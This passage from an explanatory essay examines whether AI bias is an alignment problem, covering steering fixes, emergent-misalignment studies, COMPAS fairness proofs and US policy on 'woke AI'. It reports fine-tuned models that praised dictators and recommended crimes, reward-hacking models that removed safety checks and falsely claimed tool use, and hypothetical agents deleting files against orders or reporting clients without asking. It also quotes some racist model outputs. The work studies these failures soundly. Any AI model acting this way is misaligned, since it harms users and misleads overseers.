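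In the four open models, the gaps usually fell below one percentage point and always stayed below 2.5. The method also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni group, such as Howard's or Georgetown's, even though the researchers had not used colleges to find the race direction. This supports their view that the models were reacting to race and not just to the colleges' prestige.

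The repair lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.5 points or less for Mistral and Gemma-2, but by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the two Gemma-3 models. In the realistic setting, it also raised the share of applicants the smaller Gemma-3 model accepted from 53.5% to 67%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. But this 13.5-point rise is larger than the 12-point maximum they give for the bias itself, so the repair probably affected other judgements too.

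*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) uses a related technique to look for bias that does not show in a model's ordinary decisions. It pushes the model's activations towards one group or the other and counts how many decisions change. If one direction changes more decisions than the other, the model processes the two groups asymmetrically, even if it accepts them at equal rates. Such a test might warn an employer about a bias that could appear later when realistic details are added. Karvonen and Marks saw hints that signs of race and gender inside a model predict its later bias, but had too few models to be confident.

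None of this has a close human counterpart. The Implicit Association Test measures only how fast people press keys, and researchers have to infer people's associations from that. A screen at an orchestra audition hides the musician from the judges but doesn't change any bias the judges have. Nobody can find where a recruiter's brain registers race, set it to neutral and have her read the same résumé again.

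Complexity is therefore less of a barrier in a model than in a brain, at least for someone who has a copy of the model. An employer who rents a commercial model over the internet usually cannot see or edit its activations, which is why Karvonen and Marks tried their repair only on open models. Karvonen and Marks also knew which groups to compare and had labelled examples of each. To neutralise a bias against a dialect in the same way, someone would first have to suspect the bias and collect examples of the dialect.

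## Whether bias and other alignment failures have common causes

If bias had the same cause as deception or dangerous advice, one treatment might work for all of them, and developers might not have to find and repair each bias separately. This suggests a test of the claim that bias is one case of the alignment problem. If bias and other alignment failures form a real class, they should tend to arise together, and treating one should help with the others.

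Neither result would be conclusive. Flu and malaria both cause fever, and paracetamol lowers the fever in both, but a virus causes flu and a parasite causes malaria. Two failures might likewise appear together in a model only because some training made it less likely to refuse bad requests.

The most direct test for a common cause would be to train a model on stereotypes alone and check whether it also began to deceive people or recommend crimes. The reverse test would be to train a model on some other fault and count its prejudiced answers, which is close to what research on emergent misalignment has done.

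### From insecure code to general malice

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples, in this case 6,000 samples of code with security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. This spread from a narrow fault to broadly harmful conduct is called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rate of such answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, so the flawed code alone cannot explain it.

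Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got similar results by training GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly.

To find the cause, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into recurring patterns called features. They compared each feature's average strength before and after the harmful training and picked the 1,000 that had grown most. They added these features one at a time to the original model's activations to see which made it misbehave. The most effective feature is normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from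 the misaligned models suppressed the misaligned behavior.

One proposed explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its training text. Some of those characters are more likely than others to give advice that would ruin an engine. Training the model on such advice makes it more likely to imitate those characters, including their other habits.

Nadaf's experiments on one mid-sized open model support part of this account. The model processed the same text twice, once after the speaker was described as reckless and once as careful. The difference between the two sets of activations gave a few directions that existed before any harmful training. Blocking these directions during that training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model caused as many as 45.4%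 of its answers to be misaligned. However, the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow fault, which may be why the wider misalignment didn't appear.

### How much of the harm is prejudice

In the main experiments by Wang and colleagues, another model graded how evil each answer was. Explicitly racist or sexist statements counted as evil, as did endorsing theft, fantasising about murder and wanting to control people. The grades combine all of these into a single score, so readers cannot tell from it how often the answers were prejudiced. About half of the 44 test questions concerned health, dangerous activities or unethical advice, where prejudice is unlikely to come up.

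Some of the published answers are clearly prejudiced. When asked for its views on women and men, a version of OpenAI's o3-mini without safety training recommended equality and respect. After training that rewarded insecure code, it answered that men lead and protect while women support and entice, and the phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in its reasoning. GPT-4o, with the toxic persona feature added, wrote that it would go back in time to enslave and execute more Native Americans. These examples show that prejudice can arise together with other harms, but they do not show how often this happens.

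In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that scores discrimination separately from seven other faults, including deception, dangerous content and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They tested eight open models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. Models with almost the same overall misalignment rate could differ greatly in which faults they showed. A rise in general misalignment is therefore weak evidence that a model has become more prejudiced.

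A toxic character also explains some kinds of bias better than others. It can explain why a model openly insults women, but not why one quietly favours them for jobs. It cannot explain the health-care tool, since a formula for predicting costs does not imitate anyone.

The evidence on treatment has the same gap. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and briefly trained it on correct health advice, after which only 0.5% of its answers were misaligned. Training on one subject thus reduced misalignment caused by training on another, which suggests that the harms counted in the score share a cause. But the result does not show that the treatment would reduce bias in hiring.

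### Whether there is one evil character

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that these models acquire a generally evil character. They argue that harm spreads as any other lesson does, mostly to questions that resemble the training examples. To test this, they collected 822 prompts from real users that a model could answer harmfully. They measured how far each prompt lay from the training data, using the model as it was before the harmful training:

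$$\text{distance}=1-\cos(q,c)$$

Here $q$ is the model's activation for the prompt and $c$ is its average activation for the training prompts. After the training, another model scored the answers for evil from 0 to 100. Prompts closer to the training data got more evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

Telling a model to be evil did not reliably produce this pattern. Across four models, the correlation ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 under that instruction, but it was strongly negative in all four after harmful training. Li and colleagues also did not find a single direction behind all the misaligned behavior. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction associated with its own misalignment cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a version trained on insecure code raised the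 rate to 15.3%.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. The ready-made misaligned models that Nadaf studied were trained on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. Li and colleagues also found similar directions in models trained on medical and financial advice. A shared character might therefore explain the effects of bad advice without explaining those of insecure code.

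Li and colleagues scored evil in general and did not measure prejudice separately. But if they are right, training a model on bad medical advice will make it prejudiced only to the extent that it processes questions about social groups much as it processes medical ones. Bias and other harms would then share a cause only in the sense that both come from models generalising from examples. Models also learn good conduct this way, so this shared cause is too broad to distinguish a class of failures.

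### Harmless lessons in the wrong place

A model can also learn a bias from examples that have nothing wrong with them. Farmers have good reasons to select animals by sex. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four small open models on about 1,000 questions and answers in which selecting animals by sex was appropriate, after removing the few that a grading model judged misaligned. They asked the models about gender equality among people before and after this training, and the table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

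| Model | Gender equality | Privacy | General questions used to detect emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6 → 34.4 | 1.0 → 3.8 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6 → 29.2 | 0.2 → 3.6 | 0.0 → 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0 → 43.6 | 2.4 → 8.9 | 0.0 → 1.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.4 → 51.1 | 2.2 → 7.6 | 0.2 → 1.8 |

The models became much more biased about gender but only slightly worse in other respects, and their answers about physical safety improved slightly. Bias can therefore arise almost alone, without a model becoming broadly misaligned.

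Bakman and colleagues call this context confusion and explain it by how similarly a model represents the two kinds of question. In a simplified picture, one layer of a model multiplies an activation $h$ by a table of weights $W$. If training changes the weights by $\Delta W$, the layer's output changes by

$$h(W+\Delta W)-hW=h\,\Delta W.$$

Suppose a question about choosing a calf has the activation $(3,1)$, one about choosing a manager has $(3,0)$, and one about the weather has $(0,2)$. If training on the calf question adds 1 to the weight on the first number and leaves the second weight unchanged, the outputs change by 3, 3 and 0. The training therefore changes the output for the manager question as much as for the calf question, but doesn't affect the weather question. When the researchers made the training questions less similar to the test questions inside the model, misalignment fell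 in most of their settings.

The same thing happened with other subjects. Examples about sharing research data made the models careless with users' private data, and factual descriptions of dangerous acts led them to give more unsafe advice. But the directions inside the models that produced these failures were almost unrelated to one another. The failures had the same kind of cause but did not share a single cause, so correcting one would probably not correct the others.

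The results of trying to fix these problems fit this comparison. In the privacy experiment, adding general safety examples did not reliably help, even when they outnumbered the original training examples four to one. Adding 50 examples of good answers about privacy returned the rate to its original level. It is less certain that the gender bias responds in the same way, although putting examples of good answers in the prompt nearly removed it in every experiment except the one with Llama-3-8B on gender equality.

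The models were small, and the researchers had written the test questions to resemble the training questions. But they also found the effect with 391 examples from Dolly, an existing public dataset. One example asks which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Training on choices like this made the models worse at questions such as which group of applicants to avoid if you don't want an unreliable employee. The vehicle question isn't prejudiced, so a filter for prejudiced text would be unlikely to remove it.

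### What alignment training does to racial associations

Developers treat both bias and other misconduct mainly with alignment training. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 70B before and after this training to see whether the model linked the word "black" with unpleasantness, guilt and weapons.

In the explicit test, the model rates how far it agrees with a statement, such as that "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". An unbiased model should always disagree. In the implicit test, the model pairs the words itself, and the prompt never mentions a stereotype. An unbiased model should pair "black" with the negative word about half the time.

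| Test | Before alignment training | After alignment training | Unbiased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agrees with the stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit: pairs "black" with the bad word | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Sun and colleagues propose that alignment training teaches a model to avoid stereotypes when it recognises that race is involved. In the pairing test, "black" and "white" could be colours, and a trained model that treats them as colours would not apply what it learned about race.

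They tested this idea on the smaller Llama 3 8B. They copied the model's activations for "black" and "white" from the pairing test into a new question, which asked whether a word referred to race or colour. This shifted the aligned version's answer towards colour and the original version's slightly towards race. They then fine-tuned the aligned version on 431 examples that treated the words as racial. Afterwards, it paired "black" with the bad word 42.4% of the time, down from 97.3%, and its explicit bias also fell.

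This is good evidence that recognising race changes the model's answers. But the aligned 8B model started with an explicit bias of 61.1%, so it did not show the combination of low explicit and high implicit bias that the idea was meant to explain. Alignment training may also strengthen many of the associations a model already has, which would be a simpler explanation for part of the increase in the 70B model. In the hiring experiments, models hardly responded to qualifications before this training.

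The pairing test also may not measure racial bias. Revolvers are often black, and English speakers link the colour with bad things in phrases that have nothing to do with people. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of colour words, the aligned 70B model made the stereotyped pairing only 38.5% of the time, below chance. The 91.4% figure therefore does not show that the model would treat a Black person worse.

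The experiment shows that one treatment can reduce bias on one measure and increase it on another. Bias may itself be several problems that need different remedies. Because the experiment measured only bias, it cannot show that bias responds differently from other alignment failures, such as deception.

### Refusing to answer

Alignment training reduces visible bias partly by teaching models to decline certain requests. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested seven recent models on seven tasks covering nine kinds of bias. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI safety products. In their opening example, a model refuses to choose between a Brahmin and a Chamar, members of a high and a low Indian caste, to lead a temple committee. But when the same model has to complete a sentence about a person whom others considered "pure and sacred", it picks the Brahmin.

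Models also refused to complete negative descriptions more often than positive ones. They refused 8.7% of the time when asked to fill in a caste to go with a negative word such as "polluted", and 1.0% of the time when the word was positive. Calling one caste pure can imply that others are not, so refusing only the negative descriptions leaves part of the stereotype in place.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that alignment training hides stereotypes in direct questions while leaving them in indirect ones, but their figures only partly support this. Models refused direct choices between groups more often than sentence completions (16.1% versus 9.7%). When they did answer, however, they also chose the stereotyped option more often in the direct choices (98.0% versus 81.5%). The study also compared different finished models, so unlike the Llama experiment, it cannot show what alignment training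 changed.

The results do show that refusing and stereotyping can vary separately, which matters for interpreting apparent links between bias and other failures. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) found that two models that had become less likely to refuse unsafe requests also refused fewer prompts about bias, while a loss of refusals about cybersecurity barely had that effect. A model that stops refusing may reveal stereotypes it already had, so losing both kinds of refusal together does not show that the stereotypes and the unsafe answers have the same origin.

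Direct questions can miss other failures too. Wang and colleagues studied versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Both scored zero on the main misalignment questions, but they more often removed safety checks and falsely claimed to have used tools they did not have. Like the Llama model, they did well on one test and badly on another. This similarity is a good reason to test for both bias and deception indirectly, but faults that direct questions miss can still have different causes.

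## Whether there is a single standard of fairness to align with

Developers cannot correct a bias until they know what an unbiased result would look like. This was fairly easy to settle for the health-care tool, because few people dispute that extra care should go to the sickest patients. In the best-known dispute about algorithmic bias, the two sides largely agreed on what the software did but disagreed about whether it was fair.

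### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a program that many American courts use in decisions about bail, sentences and parole. It scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, using criminal records and a questionnaire that does not ask about race. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked which defendants had been arrested for a new offence within two years. They counted any score above 4 as "higher risk". The table gives the results from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

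| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all defendants who were arrested again | 51% | 39% |
| Share rated higher risk, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Share rated low risk, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Share arrested again, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Black defendants who were not arrested again were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have received a higher-risk rating. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, disputed parts of the analysis, but its main defence was that a rating meant much the same for both groups. About six in ten people with a higher-risk rating were arrested again, whether they were Black or white.

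### Why the two standards conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that no adjustment to COMPAS could have satisfied both sides. Her argument uses four quantities, each measured separately for each group:

- the base rate, $p$, is the share of the group who reoffend;
- the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags as high risk;
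- the false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom it fails to flag;
- the positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.

In a group of $N$ people, $pN$ reoffend, and the tool correctly flags $(1-\mathrm{FNR})\,pN$ of them. For every correct flag there are $(1-\mathrm{PPV})/\mathrm{PPV}$ wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the $(1-p)N$ people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

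$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\times(1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose that in both groups 80% of flags are correct and the tool misses 20% of reoffenders. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 50%, the tool flags 400 of the 500 reoffenders. For 80% of its flags to be correct, it must also flag 100 of the other 500 people, or 20%. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 20%, it flags 160 of the 200 reoffenders and 40 of the other 800 people, or 5%. Someone who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

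A developer could reduce the first group's false positive rate to 5%, but only with a tradeoff. If 80% of that group's flags must still be correct, the tool has to miss 80% of the group's reoffenders. If it may miss only 20% of them, 94% of the group's flags will be correct, compared with 80% in the other group, so a flag will indicate a different likelihood of reoffending in each.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express probabilities. They wanted scores to be calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend. They also wanted reoffenders to have the same average score in both groups, and non-reoffenders likewise. Call these two averages $x$ and $y$. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

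$$px+(1-p)y=p,\quad\text{or}\quad y=p\,(1-x+y).$$

This can hold for two different values of $p$ only if $y=0$ and $x=1$, which means the tool predicts everyone's outcome perfectly. A tool can therefore meet all three conditions only if it never errs or the base rates are equal. The researchers also showed that a tool can come close to meeting all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

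Neither proof depends on how the ratings are produced. If a judge sorts defendants into risky and safe by intuition, the formula applies to her ratings too. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan state that their result holds equally for human decision-makers. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), which also uses data from Broward County, extends its analysis of these trade-offs to people who follow structured rules. COMPAS probably made the conflict visible because it recorded a score for every defendant, which few judges do.

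The formula takes the base rates as given, but the Broward figures count arrests. If police are more likely to arrest Black offenders than white ones, part of the 12-point gap reflects policing. Better data might then narrow the conflict, but the conflict would remain wherever the true rates differ.

### Which criteria fairness requires

These results make unfairness unavoidable only if fairness requires all the criteria. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that it doesn't, using an imaginary case about coins. Each person gets a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads and is then assigned at random to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins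 labelled 0.4.

If the coins land heads as often as their labels suggest, ten people in each room will get heads, so the base rates are equal. Yet the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and the false negative rates are 10% and 40%. The algorithm is not unfair to the people in room B, because their coins are harder to predict. Of the eleven criteria Hedden considers, he rules out all but calibration within groups. This does not fully vindicate Northpointe, because he also rules out equal PPV, the criterion the company relied on (PPV is 75% in room A and 60% in room B).

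Hedden admits that the rooms are unlike races. People have not been oppressed because of their room, and the room does not affect which coin they get. But one counterexample is enough to show that fairness does not always require a given criterion. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply that morally distinct kinds of prediction need different fairness constraints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes another, by Seth Lazar and Jake Stone. They think a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and developers could improve it without unreasonably burdening others. This gap in accuracy matters because of past injustice, which the coin case leaves out.

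Lily Hu argues against calibration, the criterion that Hedden keeps. A score that is calibrated for Black and white people will be miscalibrated for some other pair of groups unless it is perfectly accurate, so it cannot mean the same thing whatever group a person belongs to. For example, ProPublica found that 61.2% of men with a high-risk COMPAS score were arrested again within two years, but only 47.5% of women. By the kind of standard the company itself used, COMPAS was roughly fair by race but unfair by sex. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* objects instead that people do not think ordinary hiring is unfairly biased just because it is uncalibrated, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

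In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that equal PPV concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness usually concerns how to treat people. She looks instead at the ratio of false positives to false negatives. The balance a court chooses depends on how bad it thinks it is to jail someone needlessly, compared with releasing someone who reoffends. In the Broward data, the false positive rate is about 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants, but only half the false negative rate for white defendants. It looks as if someone had decided that needless detention matters less when the defendant is Black.

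But the ratio also depends on the base rate. In the worked example, the ratio is 1 for one group and 0.25 for the other, although the tool's flags are equally reliable for both groups and it misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Hellman therefore treats unequal ratios as a reason to suspect unfairness, for instance in the data, rather than as unfair in themselves. Hedden's argument is compatible with this, since he accepts that violating one of the other criteria may be some evidence of bias.

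Enforcing equal error rates can harm both groups. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, consider screening for diabetes, which benefits patients whose risk is above about 1.5%. If doctors screen everyone above that level, they miss 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients with it. Doctors could equalise these rates at 0.7% by screening white patients above a risk of 0.9% and Asian patients above 2.5%. Some white patients would then have tests with more drawbacks than benefits, and some Asian patients would go without tests they need.

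Diabetes is an easier case than bail because doctors and patients want the same thing. A defendant wants to go home, while the public wants protection, so somebody has to decide how much needless detention is acceptable. The right standard may also depend on what a court does with the score. The encyclopedia cites work by Sandra Mayson and David Grant suggesting that extra false positives seem unfair to Black inmates if a high score leads to prison, but not if it leads to helpful services. This lends some support to Narayanan's complaint that fairness metrics evaluate the algorithm apart from the institution using it.

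### Political neutrality in language models

There is a similar dispute about politics in language models. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must be truthful and prioritise accuracy and scientific inquiry. Under "ideological neutrality", they must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

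The order's definition of DEI includes discrimination by race or sex, but also incorporating concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", which many researchers use to explain discrimination. If a model's output gives unconscious bias as a possible reason why employers in the 2004 résumé audit preferred white-sounding names, readers may disagree about whether this is a reasonable hypothesis or an ideological bias.

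One of the order's examples is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers in images. Few people would defend these pictures as historically accurate. A request for a picture of an aerospace engineer is harder to judge. A model could show women in proportion to their share of the job, or half the time. The order's objection to "manipulation of racial or sexual representation" seems to rule out equal numbers. But someone who worries that pictures of mostly male engineers discourage girls from engineering may prefer equal numbers.

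The government has left much of the testing to developers. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), guidance from the White House budget office, lets agencies ask for the methods and results of a vendor's own bias tests but sets no passing score. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) notes that the guidance uses the word "woke" only in the title of the executive order.

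The guidance gives the example of testing pairs of prompts on political topics. A developer might ask a model to argue for stricter gun laws and then for looser ones, and compare how willing it is and how good the two answers are. This works well when people disagree about values, but symmetry can conflict with truth when they disagree about facts. A model that argued equally well that vaccines do and do not cause autism would pass the test but mislead people. As with COMPAS, two attractive standards conflict when the two sides differ in a relevant way, which here is how much evidence they have. Developers can leave factual questions out of the test, but people also disagree about which questions are factual.

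Tests by outsiders face the same difficulty. *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, summarises a Washington Post analysis of chatbots' answers on about 29 sensitive issues. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on nearly all of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning answers 43% of the time, both sides 47%, and never only the right-leaning side. These figures are good evidence that the models do not treat the two sides alike, but they do not show how many of the one-sided answers were wrong or where a neutral midpoint lies.

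The dispute remained open in late 2026. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, drafted a contract clause to put the principles into effect. According to 商傳媒, a trade group representing Microsoft, OpenAI and others said the draft was unworkable because its standards were vague and language models cannot be perfectly accurate. The group wanted vendors to promise only commercially reasonable efforts. Palantir and Nvidia also objected to the draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that the GSA issued a version with some of the changes industry had requested, and that this version took effect on 19 October. Four days later, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported that the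 Pentagon had sent its own purchasing officials guidance on the two principles.

### Whether other alignment problems have agreed standards

Someone could conclude that bias differs in kind from the rest of alignment. If an AI agent deletes a company's files after being told to leave them alone, people can agree that it has failed without a theory of justice. The hard part is preventing the failure, as it was with the circling boat. But even if engineers made COMPAS do exactly what any one party wanted, the others would still object.

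The contrast is less sharp in other cases. If an AI agent doing a firm's accounts finds evidence of fraud and reports it to the police without asking, the firm may call the report unauthorised, while the people it defrauded may be grateful. Developers also disagree with their users about which dangerous questions a chatbot should answer. These disputes, like the one over COMPAS, arise because the people affected want different things, a conflict that LaCroix's principals axis describes.

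Some cases of bias, however, are hardly contested. Few people would now defend taking points from medical applicants for having non-European names, or treating low medical spending as a sign of good health. In both cases, the standard was clear enough for people to identify the fault and correct it. Bias and other alignment problems both include clear and disputed cases, so contested standards do not set bias apart.

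Fairness between groups adds a difficulty of its own. A court that wants to be fair to two groups has to compare their error rates, and if their base rates differ, it cannot equalise every measure of error, even if everyone involved wants it to. Preventing unauthorised actions also involves a trade-off, because an agent that asks permission at every step will rarely overstep but will not save much time. A firm can usually settle that trade-off by deciding how many interruptions it will accept.

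## What each view implies for repairing systems and organisations

People who disagree about where a bias came from tend to choose different repairs. The table gives each view's diagnosis and first remedy, and the mistake its holders are most likely to make.

| View | Diagnosis | First remedy | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human prejudice | The model learned people's biases from data | Train the people, clean the data, hide group membership | Scrapping the model and trusting the people it learned from |
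| Institutional bias | The organisation's rules and routines disadvantage a group | Change the procedure, or what the organisation does with predictions | Overlooking a fault that a small change to the model would fix |
| Value alignment | The objective differs from what the principals value | Choose a better objective | Treating a dispute about whose values count as a technical error |
| A new kind of problem | Automation removes protections and repeats one error everywhere | Restore appeals, vary the models or withdraw them | Comparing the system with an ideal and not with what it replaced |

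Researchers have tested several of these remedies, in some cases on thousands of people.

### Changing people

If bias starts in people's minds, training might remove it. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies, with 87,418 participants, that had tried to shift people's scores on tests such as the Implicit Association Test. Some of the studies also measured behaviour. Procedures aimed directly at weakening an association lowered its score by 0.23 standard deviations on average, but changed behaviour by only 0.10. Changes in the scores did not account for the changes in behaviour.

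Most of the studies lasted a single session, and about 82% of the samples consisted entirely of university students. Only one sample in six included a measure of behaviour, and Forscher and colleagues warn that measurement problems could have hidden a link between test scores and behaviour. Still, little evidence supports selling a course on the promise that better test scores will lead to fairer decisions.

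Trials with police officers are closer to real decisions. WashU's *Commonly used police diversity training unlikely to change officers’ behavior, study finds* (2023) reports on 3,764 American officers who took one-day courses. The officers learned about bias and became more motivated to address it, but the effects were fleeting and seemed to have little influence on their work a month later. *Implicit Bias Training for Police* (2024) describes a randomised trial in New York, where 14,471 officers received a day's training, with different commands trained at different times. The researchers found no significant effect on racial disparities in stops, arrests, summonses, frisks, searches or the use of force. They cannot rule out a small effect, but with so many officers they would probably have detected a large one.

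*Disrupting the Effects of Implicit Bias* argues that training meant to reduce police officers' implicit biases is unlikely to succeed, because these biases are hard to change and nearly impossible to notice in oneself. It proposes changing the conditions in which officers use their discretion. For example, a department might stop accepting "furtive movements" as a reason for a frisk, since they were a poor predictor of weapons in New York. Someone who starts from the human-prejudice view can therefore still favour an institutional remedy.

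The most encouraging recent trial also changed the setting of a decision. In *Behaviorally designed training leads to more diverse hiring*, Arslan, Chang and colleagues (2025) worked with a telecommunications and engineering firm that operates in more than 100 countries. A randomly chosen group of managers received a link to a seven-minute video just before they chose whom to interview. In the video, two senior executives said the firm valued diversity and asked managers to consider which perspectives their team lacked. The analysis covered 10,433 vacancies and 3,385 managers, including those who never watched the video.

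Women were 3.0 percentage points more likely to be shortlisted than in the group that got no video, a relative rise of 12%. The rise in women hired was not statistically significant. Foreign applicants were 2.1 points more likely to be hired, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance. A similar video about effective teams, with no mention of diversity, had no significant effect.

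The trial does not show that managers became less prejudiced. Arslan and colleagues say the managers may have given more weight to diversity or simply done what a senior executive asked. The researchers measured who was hired, not whether equally qualified people had equal chances, so the result shows that selection became more diverse but not necessarily fairer.

### Changing what the model predicts

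On the alignment view, developers should check the objective first. The best evidence for this is the health-care tool, where changing the label removed 84% of the measured bias. In other systems, the effect of a new label depends on what causes the gap between groups.

Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, divide the gap into three parts. Let $Y^*$ be the outcome that the organisation cares about and $\Delta$ the error in the label it uses instead. Let $\varepsilon_g$ be the amount by which the model's average prediction for group $g$ misses that group's average label. The gap between the average predictions for groups 1 and 0 is then

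$$\underbrace{E[Y^*|1]-E[Y^*|0]}_{\text{real difference}}+\underbrace{E[\Delta|1]-E[\Delta|0]}_{\text{error in the label}}+\underbrace{\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_0}_{\text{error in the model}}$$

Suppose a firm wants to predict sales but trains its model on supervisors' ratings. On a 100-point scale, men's actual sales average 2 points higher than women's. Supervisors underrate women by 3 points, and the model, which was trained on few women, scores them another 1 point too low. The predicted gap is therefore 6 points. Using sales figures as the label removes 3 of them, and collecting more data on women removes 1. Even a perfect model would predict the remaining 2 points. If they arise because the firm gives men better customers, only a change in the firm will remove them.

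The same paper disputes the slogan "bias in, bias out". If judges release a Black defendant only when he seems safer than the white defendants they release, the Black defendants they release will be a safer group than the white ones. Courts learn whether a defendant returns for trial only if he was released, so a model trained on their records to predict who returns will rate Black defendants as safer. Under fairly general conditions, the more the judges discriminated, the more the model favours the people they discriminated against. A model trained to copy the judges' decisions would instead repeat their bias. Predicting which group a model will favour therefore requires knowing what the model was trained to predict, as well as whether the people behind the data were prejudiced.

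Rambachan and colleagues offer a second reading of the health-care case that is awkward for the alignment view. Hospitals and insurers may have wanted to predict cost because it affects their profits. If so, the tool had the right objective for them but the wrong one for society, and a better label would help only if somebody gave them a reason to adopt it. The manufacturer did help to correct the tool, but a firm whose profits depend on the old label may be less cooperative.

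A chatbot has no single label to replace, but its developers can give it further alignment training or edit its internal directions. Further alignment training lowered one measure of racial bias in Llama 3 but raised another. Editing internal directions requires a copy of the model and a guess about which groups to compare.

### Changing how the organisation uses predictions

Many computer scientists try to make a model fair by restricting its predictions, for instance by withholding race or requiring equal error rates during training. Rambachan and his co-authors think this is usually the wrong place to intervene. They imagine a planner who chooses who gets something scarce and wants both good results and a fairer distribution between groups. They report proofs that, for a wide class of such aims, the planner should train exactly the same model as someone who cares only about results, and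 change only the rule for using its scores. They call this "equity irrelevance".

A prediction summarises information, and a planner with more information can serve any aim at least as well as one with less. Suppose a training course has four places. The four applicants from group A have a 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% chance of finishing, and the four from group B have a 75%, 65%, 45% and 35% chance. If the planner takes the four applicants most likely to finish, A gets three places and B gets one, and an expected 3.15 people finish. A planner who wants two from each group can use the same predictions to take the top two in each, and an expected 3.10 finish.

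Now suppose the developers try to help group B by deleting a test on which its members do badly. Without the test, the model cannot distinguish between B's applicants and gives each a 55% chance of finishing. If the course still takes two people from each group, it has to pick B's two at random, and the expected number of finishers falls to 2.80. Group B bears the whole loss, because its places can go to applicants who are less likely to finish than others in the group who are turned away.

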